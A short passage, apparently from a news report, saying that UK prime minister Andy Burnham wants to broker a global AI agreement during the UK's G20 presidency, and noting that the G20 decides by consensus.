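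Stanciuc reports that the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement while the UK holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The G20 includes the US, China, India and the EU, so the governments of the main AI developers would all take part. It decides by consensus, so any one of them could block a text it disliked.
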